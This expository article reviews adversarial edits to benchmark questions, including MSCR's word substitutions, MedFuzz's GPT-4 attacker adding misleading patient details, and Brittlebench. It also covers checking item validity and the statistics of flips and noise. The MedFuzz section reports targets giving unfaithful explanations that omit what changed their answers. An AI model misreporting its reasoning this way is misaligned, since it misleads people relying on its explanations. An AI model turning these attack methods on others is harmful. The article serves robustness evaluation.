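*PivotAttack* (2026) describes another answer-only search, which looks for groups of words that together keep the model's answer from changing. Finding these groups also takes many queries, so it uses a greedy search instead of comparing many combinations. It had high success rates against Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, two families of open language models.

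### Changing one word in a mathematics problem

In *MSCR*, Sun, Dai and Ye (2026) substituted words in two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and the harder MATH500. They changed one word per question, sometimes replacing every occurrence of it. In one case, changing "Josh" to "he" led Llama 3 70B to a wrong answer.

For each word, the program collects substitutes from three sources: up to ten words from the tested model's word vectors, up to five synonyms from WordNet, and any word that BERT gives a probability above 10% of filling the gap. After filtering, it tries the substitutes one at a time and stops at the first wrong answer, which a stronger language model then checks. The search needs only the tested model's final answers, but the word vectors are part of that model's weights, so a tester with black-box access would have to take them from another model.

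The largest accuracy loss in *MSCR* was 49.89 percentage points on GSM8K, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, fell from 85.90% to 36.01%. The largest loss on MATH500 was 35.40 points, for gemma-2-9b-it. Larger models generally lost less than smaller ones in the same family.

| Model | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
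| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 85.9% | 36.0% | 76.2% | 49.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 94.1% | 54.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |
| gemma-2-9b-it | 90.8% | 53.1% | 47.0% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.9% | 65.4% | 57.6% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 94.4% | 75.6% | 93.0% | 79.2% |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 98.1% | 77.8% | 92.0% | 75.0% |

Some of these losses may have nothing to do with the edits. Sun and colleagues ran the models with a setting that makes their outputs vary, and the search stopped at the first error. If a model makes a random error on a question at a rate *e*, the chance of at least one error in *k* tries is

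$$1-(1-e)^k$$

Each word can have up to 24 substitutes, so a 40-word problem could produce up to 960 edited versions. Even if the model made a random error only once in 1,000 tries, there would be a 39% chance of at least one error in 500 tries. Sun and colleagues ran each experiment three times and got similar results, but every run had the same chance of producing a random error. A better control would be to ask the *unedited* question as many times as the search tries edited ones, also stopping at the first error.

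### Searching on a substitute model

When queries to the target are limited, a tester can search on another model and send only the finished edits to the target. Sun and colleagues edited questions to make gemma-3-27b-it fail, then tested o3 and GPT-4o on them. On GSM8K, o3's accuracy fell from 97.4% to 81.5% and GPT-4o's from 96.3% to 79.1%. The search had not used either model, so a build-up of random errors can't explain these losses.

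The likely explanations are that the three models share a weakness or that the edits changed the problems and made the recorded answers wrong. On GSM8K, o3 lost 78% as many points as the Gemma model that the search had targeted, but on MATH500 it lost only 40% as many. Transfer was also weaker in Jin and colleagues' experiments, where two older networks correctly classified about 85% of the edited long film reviews that BERT had got wrong. Such strong transfer to a more capable model on GSM8K is a good reason to check the edited questions by hand.

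A substitute model can also suggest which cue to test. *Patch Shortcuts* (Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, 2021) tested an image classifier that decided whether a traffic scene contained a car. The researchers could see only the classifier's outputs, but they had its training data, which a tester with black-box access normally lacks. They used the data to train BagNet, a network that scores each small patch of an image separately and averages the scores. This makes it easy to see which patches count as evidence for a car.

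They looked for patches that BagNet strongly associated with cars but that contained no part of one, and found patches showing trash cans and kerbs. They then took images without cars, copied each patch to 198 positions in the image it came from, and tested the target on the edited images. The share of images that the target wrongly labelled "car" rose from 10% to 20%.

Pasting a patch into an image creates artificial edges, so Rosenzweig and colleagues also ran controls. The suspected patches produced an error in about 21 positions per image on average, compared with 12 for random patches without cars. Shuffling the pixels inside the suspected patches reduced this to 5, and filling them with their average colour reduced it to 8. The edges therefore account for only part of the effect.

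This approach finds only weaknesses that the substitute shares with the target. AddAny's word strings, for example, were much less effective against models other than the one used to find them. If edits found on the substitute fail against the target, a direct search might still find others that work.

### MedFuzz: one language model edits questions for another

A language model can also search for edits. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) used one to edit questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. MedFuzz is named after fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it unexpected inputs.

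They began with an assumption built into the exam. Its guidelines don't allow question writers to use a patient's background to make a wrong option attractive through stereotypes or medical misconceptions. But doctors routinely learn such details about real patients and may include them when asking a language model for advice, so a high score on the exam doesn't show that a model can handle these details.

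The target model first answered the original question by writing a paragraph of reasoning, rating its confidence in each option from 1 to 5, and then choosing one. If the choice was correct, the attacking model, GPT-4, received the question, the correct answer, the reasoning and the ratings. GPT-4 then planned an edit and rewrote the question. Its instructions were to add patient characteristics that encouraged bad reasoning, without adding real evidence for a wrong option or changing the right answer.

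The target then answered the new version in a fresh session. If the target was right again, GPT-4 analyzed why the edit had failed and tried another. The loop ended when the target made a mistake or GPT-4 had made five attempts.

In the case Ness and colleagues describe most fully, a six-year-old African American boy has jaundice, anaemia and severe bone pain. His blood contains elongated, curved cells, and the right diagnosis is sickle cell disease. GPT-4 added that his family had a low income and poor access to healthcare, and that he had often been to hospital for minor ailments. It also added that his parents believed in herbal remedies and came from a region where haemoglobin C (HbC), another inherited blood condition, was more common, and that his sibling had alpha-thalassaemia. The target, GPT-3.5, changed its answer from sickle cell disease to HbC.

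The details about HbC and the sibling make other inherited blood conditions somewhat more likely, so they are more than stereotypes, and GPT-4 arguably broke its instructions. Ness and colleagues reply that diagnosing these conditions without the relevant test results would be a mistake.

They ran the procedure five times on 1,181 questions and averaged the results. They left out incoherent answers and cases that triggered a model's content policy, so the scores don't show how often the models refused. Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz* (2024), a blog post about the study, gives the accuracy of seven models before the edits and after one to four attempts:

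| Target model | Unedited | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 3 attempts | 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87.4% | 74.4% | 72.6% | 69.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 77.4% | 70.6% | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.9% | 66.4% | 57.8% | 52.5% | 48.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 56.0% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.2% | 48.5% | 41.2% | 36.8% | 33.0% |
| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0% | 42.7% | 35.3% | 32.2% | 28.8% |
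| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.4% | 13.4% |

Ness and colleagues suggest that accuracy may be levelling off as the number of attempts grows. Later attempts did lower accuracy less for most of the models, but GPT-4 lost more on the fourth attempt than on the second and third combined. The researchers also describe GPT-4 and Claude as still comparable to people, who average 76.6% on the exam. However, both models scored at least ten percentage points below that after four attempts, and the people had answered unedited questions.

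Random errors can build up here too. A model that guessed among four options and ignored the question would score 25% before the edits. With four attempts at editing each question, it would have to guess right on the original and all four edited versions, so its score would fall to 0.1% even though no edit had affected it. The real models weren't guessing blindly, but they ran on a setting that makes answers vary, and a model that was unsure of a question had several chances to get it wrong.

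### What the explanations left out

Ness and colleagues also checked the reasoning that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave after changing to a wrong answer. The reasoning left out all of the added information in 10% to 20% of these cases, and at least one added detail in most of them. They call such explanations unfaithful because, in their view, the edit must have caused the change.

The 10% to 20% figure is the stronger evidence. GPT-4 often added several details, and an explanation could reasonably leave out any that had no effect on the answer. Even when the reasoning mentions none of them, the answer may have changed because of random error.

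In one such case, the question described a homeless man with a disease that attacks the lungs and kidneys. GPT-4 added that he was Native American and had a history of substance abuse. The target then chose a combination of two treatments instead of three, and its explanation mentioned neither added detail. But its reasoning had hardly changed. Its explanations before and after the edit listed the same two treatments as standard and the third as one that doctors could also consider. The target may have been close to choosing either option from the start.

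Visible reasoning therefore helps a tester choose the next edit, but it doesn't reliably show why an edit worked. To find out which detail mattered, the tester could remove the added details one at a time and run the question repeatedly.

### Thirty control edits

To check whether a successful edit had worked because of its content, Ness and colleagues compared it with 30 control edits. GPT-4 wrote the controls by replacing words in the edit while keeping its grammar and length. In a control for the sickle-cell case, the parents were researchers in a region where malaria was more common, the boy was well nourished and rarely went to hospital, and the family believed in modern medicine.

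Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the probability that the target answers the original question correctly, *p*<sub>a</sub> the probability after the successful edit, and *p*<sub>c,i</sub> the probability after control edit *i*. The test measures how far each edit moved the probability, then calculates the share of the *M* controls that moved it at least as far as the successful edit did:

$$p=\frac{1}{M}\,\#\big\{i:\ |p_{c,i}-p_0|\ \ge\ |p_a-p_0|\big\}$$

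This share is the p-value. A small p-value means that few edits of the same form had as large an effect. Ness and colleagues call this procedure a permutation test.

In the sickle-cell case, none of the 30 controls had as large an effect as the edit, so the reported p-value is below 1/30. That is evidence that the content of the edit mattered, but not that the stereotypes did, because the control described above also removed the real medical clue about HbC. A closer control would have kept the clues about inherited conditions and changed only the details about poverty, hospital visits and herbal remedies.

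The main text gives p-values of .1, .16, .5 and .63 for the remaining cases. With the sickle-cell case, that makes five values, but Ness and colleagues say they tested four cases. Their appendix gives .1, .1666 and .1666 for the other three, so .5 and .63 don't match any case they describe. With either set of values, only the sickle-cell edit clearly stood out from its controls.

Even that result is weaker than it looks because of how the researchers selected the cases. GPT-4 ranked the successful attacks on GPT-3.5, the doctors on the team read the top ten, and they picked four to test. With four cases, there is about a 12% chance that at least one edit would beat all 30 of its controls by luck.

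The search also gave the successful edits an advantage, because GPT-4 had up to five attempts at each question while each control was a single attempt. Even if five attacking edits were no more damaging than the controls, one of them would still be the most damaging of the 35 edits 14% of the time. A fairer test would select cases at random and search equally hard for each control.

### A fixed set of edits or a new search for each model

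A tester can give every model the same edited questions, which keeps their scores comparable, or search for new edits for each model. In a later medical test, described in PsyPost's *Top AI models fail spectacularly when faced with slightly altered medical questions*, researchers gave six models the same questions with the right option replaced by "None of the other answers". Scores fell by about 9% to 16% for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, over 25% for GPT-4o, and nearly 40% for Llama 3.3 70B. These losses are directly comparable, but they apply only to this kind of edit. A model that handles it well may still be misled by a patient's background.

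Adaptive searches look for whatever makes a particular model fail, so they can find weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a fixed set. But the resulting score also depends on the attacking model, the number of attempts and the stopping rule. In the MedFuzz results, Claude scored higher than GPT-4 after one attempt, lower after two and three, and higher again after four, so their ranking depends on when the tester stops. Using GPT-4 as the attacker may also have affected the comparison, since it was attacking a copy of itself in one case and a different model in the other.

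A prepared set can be harsher than a search. In *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, Manczak, Lin and colleagues wrote several follow-ups for each MedQA question. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 93.9% to 25.5% when a follow-up added context in the style of documents from a search system. This drop is much larger than any in the MedFuzz results. Part of it may have occurred because the model trusted a bad source, as with Lee and colleagues' distractors.

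A tester can combine the two approaches by searching for edits on one group of models, freezing them, and then comparing a different group on the frozen set. Sun and colleagues' results allow this comparison for o3 and GPT-4o, which lost 15.9 and 17.2 points respectively on the same GSM8K edits. Including gemma-3-27b-it, which lost 20.3 points, would be unfair because the search had selected those edits to make that model fail.

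## Checking that edited questions are still fair

A program that keeps whichever edit makes a model fail will also keep edits that spoil the question, because a model marked against a wrong key fails too. Before reading anything into a lower score, a tester has to check that the edited questions meet four requirements:

1. The recorded answer is correct.
2. The item can still be answered, which means that it contains enough information and only one answer fits.
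3. The text is natural enough for the claim the tester wants to make.
4. Competent people still answer correctly about as often as they did before.

An edit that meets the first two is valid in the sense used so far. How much the third matters depends on the claim. AddAny's strings of random words can show that a model is easy to distract, but showing how it copes with ordinary users requires text that they might write.

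In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) edited an MMLU item about the psychologist Abraham Maslow. The item asks which of four approaches expresses his idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The correct option, D, is "Hierarchy of needs", the usual name for his theory. The first two edits in the table are theirs, and the other three are hypothetical.

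| Edit | Key correct? | Answerable? | Natural? | Do people succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the words of the question, so that Maslow's name comes last in its sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Change "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" and reword the other options too | Yes | Yes | No | Probably less often |
| Move the right option from D to A, but leave the key at D | No | Yes | Yes | They find the answer and lose the mark |
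| Replace a wrong option with "Maslow's pyramid" | Only partly | No, two options are right | Yes | Some choose the other right option |
| Put the question in the middle of 200 pages of lecture notes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Many miss it |

"Ladder of necessities" describes the theory well enough, and D is still the best option. But psychologists don't call it that, and a student who learned the theory by its usual name might hesitate. A model that gets this version wrong has failed to recognise a reworded technical term, which is weaker evidence of a shortcut than getting the reordered question wrong.

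### What each kind of check can catch

Some edits are guaranteed to keep the right answer. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) lists 68 ready-made edits, including several for JSON Schema, a formal language that specifies what a data file may contain. Reordering a schema's properties doesn't change which files the schema accepts, so nobody needs to check each case. Few edits to ordinary language are guaranteed to be safe in this way. For example, another edit on the list removes accents from letters, which is harmless in "café" but can turn some words into others.

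A solver can compute the right answer to an edited logic problem, as in Thatikonda and colleagues' study, but a reader has to check that the English sentence still matches the formula.

People can check a benchmark by answering its questions or by reviewing its answer keys, and the two methods give different error rates. For *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on the audiovisual arts, two experts independently answered 320 questions and matched the key 86.6% and 84.4% of the time. Counting every mismatch as a bad key would give an error rate of around 15%. But when a third expert compared the disputed answers with the clips, only 17 of the 320 keys (5.3%) needed changing. The other mismatches were mistakes by the experts or matters of interpretation. Having people answer the questions is therefore the right way to check the fourth requirement, but checking the first requires someone to compare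 the key with the evidence.

Model judges are cheaper than either. *VADE* (2026) had Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra look for faults in 50 professional tasks from each of four fields. In finance, the two models flagged 14 and 12 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed faults in five of those. The reviewers confirmed two in energy and none in medicine. *VADE* recommends screening tasks with models first, then having an expert check the ones they flag.

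A false alarm only wastes time, but a bad edit that a judge misses ends up in the results. Asking for several opinions doesn't necessarily solve this, because they can agree and still be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), all eight candidate answers agreed on more than half of the questions in three medical benchmarks, and 13% to 22% of these unanimous answers differed from the answer key, though some of the keys may have been wrong. Retrieving counter-evidence and showing it to the model overturned only 14.0% to 26.5% of the wrong unanimous answers, along with 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

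Tests of a model judge may also overstate how well it performs. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which covers tasks such as summarising code, warns that model judges often appear to match or surpass human raters when researchers pool the raters' labels, because pooling hides how much the raters disagreed.

### Automatic filters let bad edits through

Programs that search for edits usually include a filter meant to preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested how well the filters work in TextFooler and in GeneticAttack, another program that substitutes synonyms. Both programs reject substitutes too far from the original word in a space of word meanings.

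Morris and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on three sets of reviews and GeneticAttack against an older neural network on one, using 1,000 examples from each set. They then asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler's edits averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70, both below the minimum average of 4 ("agree") that the researchers had set.

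The wording of that question mattered because earlier studies had often asked people how "similar" two texts were, and a reader may well call two sentences similar when they differ by one word, even if that word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues also ran a grammar checker, which found more errors in the edited text than in the original for half of TextFooler's edits.

One film review says the film's makers "deliver a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride". TextFooler changed this to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT switched its answer from positive to negative, which counted as a success for TextFooler. But a person might well call the new sentence negative too, in which case BERT's new answer was right and the answer key, which still said positive, was wrong.

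Next, they kept TextFooler's search but replaced its filter with the grammar checker and thresholds based on human judgements. The share of texts on which the search fooled the model fell from over 80% to under 20%. A stricter filter also throws out good edits, so not all the lost edits were necessarily bad. Some of the remaining edits were hard to fault. For example, one review advises readers to "skip the film" and buy the soundtrack, and changing "film" to "films" made BERT classify it as positive.

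Differences in how strict the filters were had also distorted comparisons between the two programs. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than the published figure for GeneticAttack, but TextFooler let substitutes differ more from the original. When Morris and colleagues gave both searches the same limits, GeneticAttack's search succeeded more often.

Filters for images have the same weakness. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, studied edits that developers use to train models out of shortcuts, such as replacing the background of a photograph. An automatic validator checks whether the object is still intact. In one experiment, a second network learned to propose edits and ended up painting over the object. The validator, an image-and-text model called CLIP, accepted 79% to 92% of those edits.

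Even a small share of such mistakes in training data can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Alavi used photographs of birds with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark, and trained a model on edits that changed only the background. The model's accuracy on the hardest group of pictures was 93.4%, but it fell to 63.4% when 5% of the training edits had the wrong kind of bird pasted in under the old label. This result doesn't carry over to tests, where a bad edit spoils only its own item.

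Alavi also found that when a program generated the new backgrounds, at most 0.3% of the accepted edits damaged the bird, but only 14% to 43% changed the type of background. A model that passes a test made of such edits may still depend on the background, because the type of background stayed the same in most of them.

### "Same meaning" and "same correct answer"

Most filters and judges check whether an edit preserves meaning, but a test item is valid only if its recorded answer is correct. An edit can meet one of these conditions and fail the other. Morris and colleagues give the example of a task where a model classifies a passage as Modern or Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct answer. Conversely, changing "romantic" to "comic" in a glowing film review changes its meaning, but the correct sentiment label is still "positive".

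Tran measured the first standard for the perturber catalogue, using Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to compare 313 pairs of original and edited texts three times each. The model found the same meaning at a rate of 1.00 for formatting edits, such as doubled spaces, and 0.74 for word-level edits, such as typos and synonyms. The average was 0.67 across all the edits that Tran classes as natural and meaning-preserving. As a control, the model also rated edits that change the content, for example by adding hidden instructions, and found the same meaning at a rate of 0.15.

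A judge that approved any edit close to the original would also have produced high rates, so Tran measured how many characters each edit changed. This number was only weakly related to the judge's verdict. The control also suggests that the judge wasn't simply approving small edits, since it clearly distinguished the two groups of edits.

The share of natural edits that spoil a question may be less than a third. Some edits put an emotional plea or a persona in front of the text, which changes the message but not the answer to "What is the capital of France". The judge also gave low ratings to the JSON Schema edits, even though those are equivalent by construction. *Brittlebench*, another 2026 study of reworded prompts, asked its judges whether the crucial information was still there, and they said yes in 99.8% of cases. The difference in what the judges were asked may explain much of the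 gap between 67% and 99.8%, although the edits and texts differed too.

The judge could also be too lenient. It passed an edit that turns "What is the capital of France" into a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which "Paris" doesn't seem to answer. Tran used only six inputs, so the rates show that the method works, but they don't show how safe any particular edit is.

The share of accepted edits that are bad depends on how many edits were bad before judging. Suppose we treat Tran's two averages as acceptance rates, so that a judge accepts 67% of good edits and 15% of bad ones. If 200 of 1,000 edits are bad, the judge accepts 536 good ones and 30 bad ones, so about 5% of the accepted edits are bad. If 500 are bad, that share rises to 18%. Searching for edits that make the model answer wrongly tends to produce a higher share of bad edits than applying edits at random, so more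 of the edits the same judge accepts will be bad.

In the first case, the judge also rejects 264 valid edits. Alavi points out that if a validator tends to reject valid edits that would have changed a model's answer, the remaining set understates how much the model relies on shortcuts.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and an unchecked drop

Kostić and colleagues set out to compare two kinds of rewording that should leave the truth of a sentence unchanged. For the first, a version of Llama 3.3 70B replaced words with synonyms and was told to preserve the meaning and any specialist terms. For the second, a program analysed each sentence's grammar and chose a restructuring that its rules allowed. For instance, it chose to make an active sentence passive only if the sentence had a direct object and the main verb wasn't "have". Llama then made the change.

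They tested 23 models on MMLU, on 1,000 questions from SQuAD, and on AMEGA, a set of clinical cases with free-form answers. The average losses were:

| Benchmark | Measure | Synonyms | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Accuracy, in points | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD | F1, in points | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| AMEGA | Score out of 50 | 1.25 | 0.54 |

They conclude that models rely more on surface patterns of words than on an abstract grasp of language. That may be right, but they report no human check of the edited questions, and the Maslow item shows that the instruction to keep specialist terms did not always work. The SQuAD result also gives some reason for doubt. On SQuAD, they told Llama to leave the answer's wording in the passage unchanged, and synonyms did little more harm than restructuring. On MMLU, where Llama could rewrite the answer options, synonyms did almost five times as much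 harm as restructuring. The reworded options could explain part of this difference, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

Larger models lost more points on MMLU, which Kostić and colleagues interpret as greater fragility. But GPT-OSS-120b had more accuracy to lose than the much smaller gemma-3-1b-it. It fell 9.7 points from 86.1%, while gemma-3-1b-it fell 2.7 points from 38.8%. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so GPT-OSS-120b lost 16% of its above-chance accuracy and gemma-3-1b-it lost 20%.

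Spoiled questions would produce much the same pattern. If a share *b* of the edited items had become impossible to answer and a model guessed on those, a model with an original accuracy of *a* would lose

$$b\,(a-0.25)$$

For this to explain GPT-OSS-120b's whole loss, *b* would have to be about 16% of items. That seems high, but a reviewer could roughly check it by reading 100 of the edited questions.

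### How much of a drop could bad edits explain?

Suppose that a model's accuracy falls by 8 points after an edit. A reviewer draws 100 edited items at random and finds that 6 have wrong keys. Each wrong key can turn at most one right answer into a recorded error. If *D* is the observed drop and *w* is the share of edited items with wrong keys, then

$$\text{drop on correctly keyed items}\ \ge\ D-w$$

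with everything measured in percentage points of the whole test. Up to 6 of the 8 points could therefore be an artefact, which leaves at least 2 that the wrong keys can't explain.

But 6% is only an estimate from 100 items. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%. If the true share were 8% or more, wrong keys could account for the entire drop. A larger audit narrows the range, but slowly:

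| Items audited | Wrong keys found | 95% interval | Could wrong keys explain all 8 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 2.2% to 12.6% | Yes |
| 500 | 30 | 4.1% to 8.5% | Yes, just |
| 1,000 | 60 | 4.6% to 7.7% | No |

Reading the failures usually takes less work. Suppose that on a test of 1,000 items, 80 results changed from right to wrong and none changed the other way. If a reviewer found wrong answer keys in 50 of those 80, only 30 would remain, and the real drop would be about 3 points. Jia and Liang checked their failures this way and found one contradiction in 100, so wrong keys can't have mattered much there. Reviewers should not know which items the model failed, because that could influence their judgement, so it helps to mix in some items that the model got right.

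An audit that finds no bad edits still leaves some uncertainty. Alavi had 50 accepted edits of each type audited before using them for training. Every audited edit that pasted in the wrong bird was bad, so that type failed. The background and watermark edits passed, but the upper limit on their share of bad edits was 5.8%, which is about the limit when a sample of 50 contains no bad edits.

A second judge can help a reviewer decide what to check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts checked 100 medical claims that an automatic verifier had accepted and found 5 wrong. Accepted claims that another model had disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for claims drawn at random. Disputed claims were overrepresented in the sample, so the raw 5% was too high. The weighted estimate was 3.2%, with an interval of 0.7%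 to 6.7%. A tester who concentrates on disputed edits needs to make the same correction.

### Keys that were wrong before the edit

An audit that only compares the two versions of a question will miss errors in the original answer key. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) covers a study, released on 1 December, in which Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer, and it differed from the key. Reviewers could settle 63 of these. The key was wrong in all 63, and the models' answer was right in 61.

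One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports an entertainment system made in China. According to the answer key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. This is the textbook answer, because the purchase and the import cancel out in GDP.

In this study, unanimous disagreement among the models reliably identifies wrong answer keys, but it misses most of them. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had corrected 85 keys among the same questions. The models unanimously disagreed with the original key in only 34 of those cases, so this method would have missed the other 51 (60%).

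Together, the two reviews found 114 wrong keys, about 2.1% of the 5,406 questions. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), the paper behind MMLU-Redux, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error of some kind.

Errors already in the benchmark affect a test differently from errors introduced by editing. When an edit preserves the answer, a wrong key stays wrong. A model that gives the true answer to both versions is marked wrong both times, which makes both scores too low but doesn't affect the drop between them. The drop changes only if the model's answer changes. For example, a model might give the key's wrong answer to the original question, perhaps because it had memorised it, then give the true answer to the edited one, and the tester would record this improvement as a failure.

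In the worked example, suppose the reviewer had looked only for recorded answers that the edit made wrong, and that another 2.1% were wrong from the start. In the worst case, these would add 2.1 points to the 6, enough to explain the whole drop without any allowance for sampling error. This is unlikely for a capable model, because it would have to have matched the wrong answer on every one of those items before the edit and on none afterwards. Asking the reviewer whether each recorded answer is correct, instead of whether the edit made it wrong, avoids the problem.

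Faulty answer keys tend to be more common among questions that strong models get wrong. *From Small to Large* (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 audit the keys of 612 medical questions. Claude chose its own answer to each question and then rated the key, without seeing how other models had answered. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. Objections survived this review for 65 of the 107 questions that all twelve tested models had missed, and for none of a sample of 60 that all twelve had answered correctly. Some of the surviving objections were about ambiguous questions or outdated answers rather than plain errors.

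Removing all 125 questions with surviving objections raised every model's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed their ranking. Corrections can have a much larger effect. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) describes a benchmark on which DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-last to second place after a revision.

Edits meant to fix a benchmark can introduce new flaws. Balepur and colleagues used BenchMarker to audit 12 benchmarks and found that earlier attempts to make multiple-choice questions harder had lowered accuracy, but had also introduced implausible wrong options and questions with more than one right answer. Accuracy may therefore have fallen partly because right answers were marked wrong.

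## Scoring the result and separating it from noise

A lower score can be misleading even when every edited question is sound. Many models answer the same question differently on different runs, so some answers would have changed without any edit. The change in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others.

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 items correctly before an answer-preserving edit and 378 afterwards. Perhaps 22 items went from right to wrong and nothing else changed. Or perhaps 40 went from right to wrong and 18 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 4.4 points either way, but in the second case 58 items flipped, or 11.6% of the test. If *b* items go from right to wrong, *c* go from wrong to right, and the test has *n* items, then

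$$\text{net drop}=\frac{b-c}{n}\qquad\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{b+c}{n}$$

### Testing the flips

McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, uses only the items that flipped. If the edit made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, so 58 flips should split roughly 29 to 29, like coin tosses. The test measures how far the real split is from even:

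$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{22^2}{58}\approx 8.3$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 0.4% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.004). The same net drop can be much stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many flips lie behind it:

| Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net drop | Items that flipped | McNemar's statistic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 4.4 points | 4.4% | 22.0 | below 0.001 |
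| 40 | 18 | 4.4 points | 11.6% | 8.3 | 0.004 |
| 92 | 70 | 4.4 points | 32.4% | 3.0 | 0.08 |

A tester who kept only the two accuracies, 80% and 75.6%, would have to treat them as results from separate sets of questions. That comparison gives a *p* of about 0.09, because it allows for one set being harder than the other. Here the items are the same, so pairing them removes that uncertainty and gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 to 7.4 points for the drop.

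With about two dozen flips or fewer, the tester should use exact coin-toss probabilities instead of the formula. The test also assumes that items are independent, which isn't true if several questions share a passage or are versions of one original. If wrong answer keys caused 8 of the 40 losses, the split would be 32 to 18 and *p* would rise to about 0.05.

### Rerunning the unedited items

McNemar's test shows whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain, but not how many of the 58 flips the edit caused. To estimate that number, the tester runs the unedited items again with the same settings and counts the flips between the two unedited runs.

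Suppose 38 of the 500 items change result between two runs of the unedited questions. Since nothing changed between the runs, about 19 should be losses and 19 gains. The edit produced 40 losses and 18 gains, so ordinary variation could account for nearly all the gains and about half the losses, leaving about 20 flips to explain. Reporting that the edit changed the result on 11.6% of items would overstate its effect, since 7.6% change without an edit. The remaining 4% is a rough figure, because both counts could easily differ by several items on another run.

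The number of rerun flips depends on how sure the model is of each answer. If it gets an item right with probability *s*, two runs will disagree with probability

$$2s(1-s)$$

This is 50% when *s* is one half and 9.5% when *s* is 95%. A model for which *s* is one half on 76 items, and whose answers never vary on the other 424, would average 38 flips.

The two comparisons can disagree. If the edit had produced 29 losses and 29 gains, accuracy would not have changed and McNemar's statistic would have been zero. But there would still have been 20 more flips than on a rerun, which would suggest that the edit helped on some items and hurt on others.

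### Paying for the worst of several tries

Random errors build up when a tester keeps the worst of several edits, as they may have done in the *MSCR* and MedFuzz searches. If a model errs at random 5% of the time, the probability that it fails at least one of five independent tries is

$$1-0.95^5\approx 22.6\%$$

On 500 items, the expected number of errors rises from 25 to 113 even if none of the edits has any effect. Compared with a single try at the original question, the edits would appear to have lowered the model's accuracy by almost 18 points, so the model also needs five tries at the original.

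The 22.6% figure assumes that errors are independent across tries. If the model always failed the same 25 items, five tries would produce errors on only those 25. Real models fall somewhere in between, so the tester has to run the original five times instead of relying on the formula.

Choosing the edit with the worst *average* lowers the score less, because random errors partly cancel over many items. Suppose six edits have no effect, but their measured accuracies vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point. The worst of the six will then be about 1.3 points low. The same problem affects significance tests. A tester who tries 15 edits that have no effect has about a 54% chance of finding at least one with a *p* below 0.05, if the tests are independent.

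### Brittlebench: fifteen edits that should not matter

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, measured how much models' results vary when the wording or layout of a question changes but the answer doesn't. They first released the study in March and revised it in October. Its 15 edits fall into four groups:

- Word-level edits add typos, delete common words such as "of", merge or split words, or insert extra spaces.
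- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the text.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory restatement.
- Paraphrasing has GPT-4o change the vocabulary, the sentence structure, or whatever it likes.

Some of these edits are harsh. The typo program, for example, gives each word a 50% chance of an error. The researchers ran eight models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU. The table shows each model's average accuracy on the original questions and how many points it lost on the worst edit in each group.

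| Model | Original accuracy | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
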